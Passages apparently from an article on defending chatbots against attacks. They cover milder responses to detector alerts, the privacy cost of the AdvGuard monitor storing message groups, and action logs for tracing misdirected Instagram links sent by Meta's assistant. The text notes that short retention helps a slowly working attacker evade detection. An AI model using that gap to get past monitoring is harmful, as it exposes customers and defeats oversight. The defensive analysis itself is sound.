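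A deployer can make false alarms less disruptive by responding with something milder than a block. After an alert, the software could switch off the chatbot's tools for the rest of the conversation, ask the customer to sign in again or pass the chat to an employee. These responses cut off an attacker's access to the tools, which matters most, while delaying an honest customer by a minute or two.

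Privacy is harder to protect, because a system that compares messages over time has to store some information about them. Customers tell chatbots where they live, what they have bought and sometimes that they are ill or short of money. A store of these conversations would be as useful to a thief as it is to an investigator.

AdvGuard keeps only the 20 most suspicious groups of messages in each session and can clear its records every 24 hours. This limits what it stores, but Nayan and colleagues acknowledge that it also helps an attacker who works slowly. Detecting a pattern over several months would require keeping everyone's data for that long, and nearly all of it would be about people who have done nothing wrong.

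Action logs are much less intrusive. To find the misdirected Instagram links, Meta would have needed only the account, the time, the registered address and the address that received the link, not what anyone typed to the assistant.
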